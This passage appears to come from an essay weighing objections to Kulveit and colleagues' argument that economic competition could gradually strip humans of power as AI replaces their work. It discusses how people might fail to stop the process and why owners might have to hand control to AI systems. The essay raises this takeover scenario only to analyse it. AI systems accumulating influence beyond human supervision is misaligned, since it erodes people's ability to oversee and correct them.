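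An obvious objection is that people would notice and agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend part of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, so people would become less able to resist as their work became less needed. This explains why people might fail to stop the process at a late stage, but not why they would wait that long. Most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast, while they still have votes and most of the jobs. Governments have also restricted profitable technologies before, as in 1987, when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers could offer substitutes for those chemicals, and a company may find no equally cheap substitute for AI.

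People can also notice a threat more easily than they can act on it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, feared losing his job to self-driving trucks but said he could do nothing to control AI. The millions who agree with him face the same collective-action problem, so much depends on whether governments act while they still need people's votes and taxes.

A second objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, power will pass to the owners, who are human. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition may force the owners to delegate as well, because AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. That is plausible for a company facing strong competition, but less so for one with no serious rivals, whose owners could keep control. People who lost their influence to a few such owners would at least have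 human opponents they could identify and unite against.
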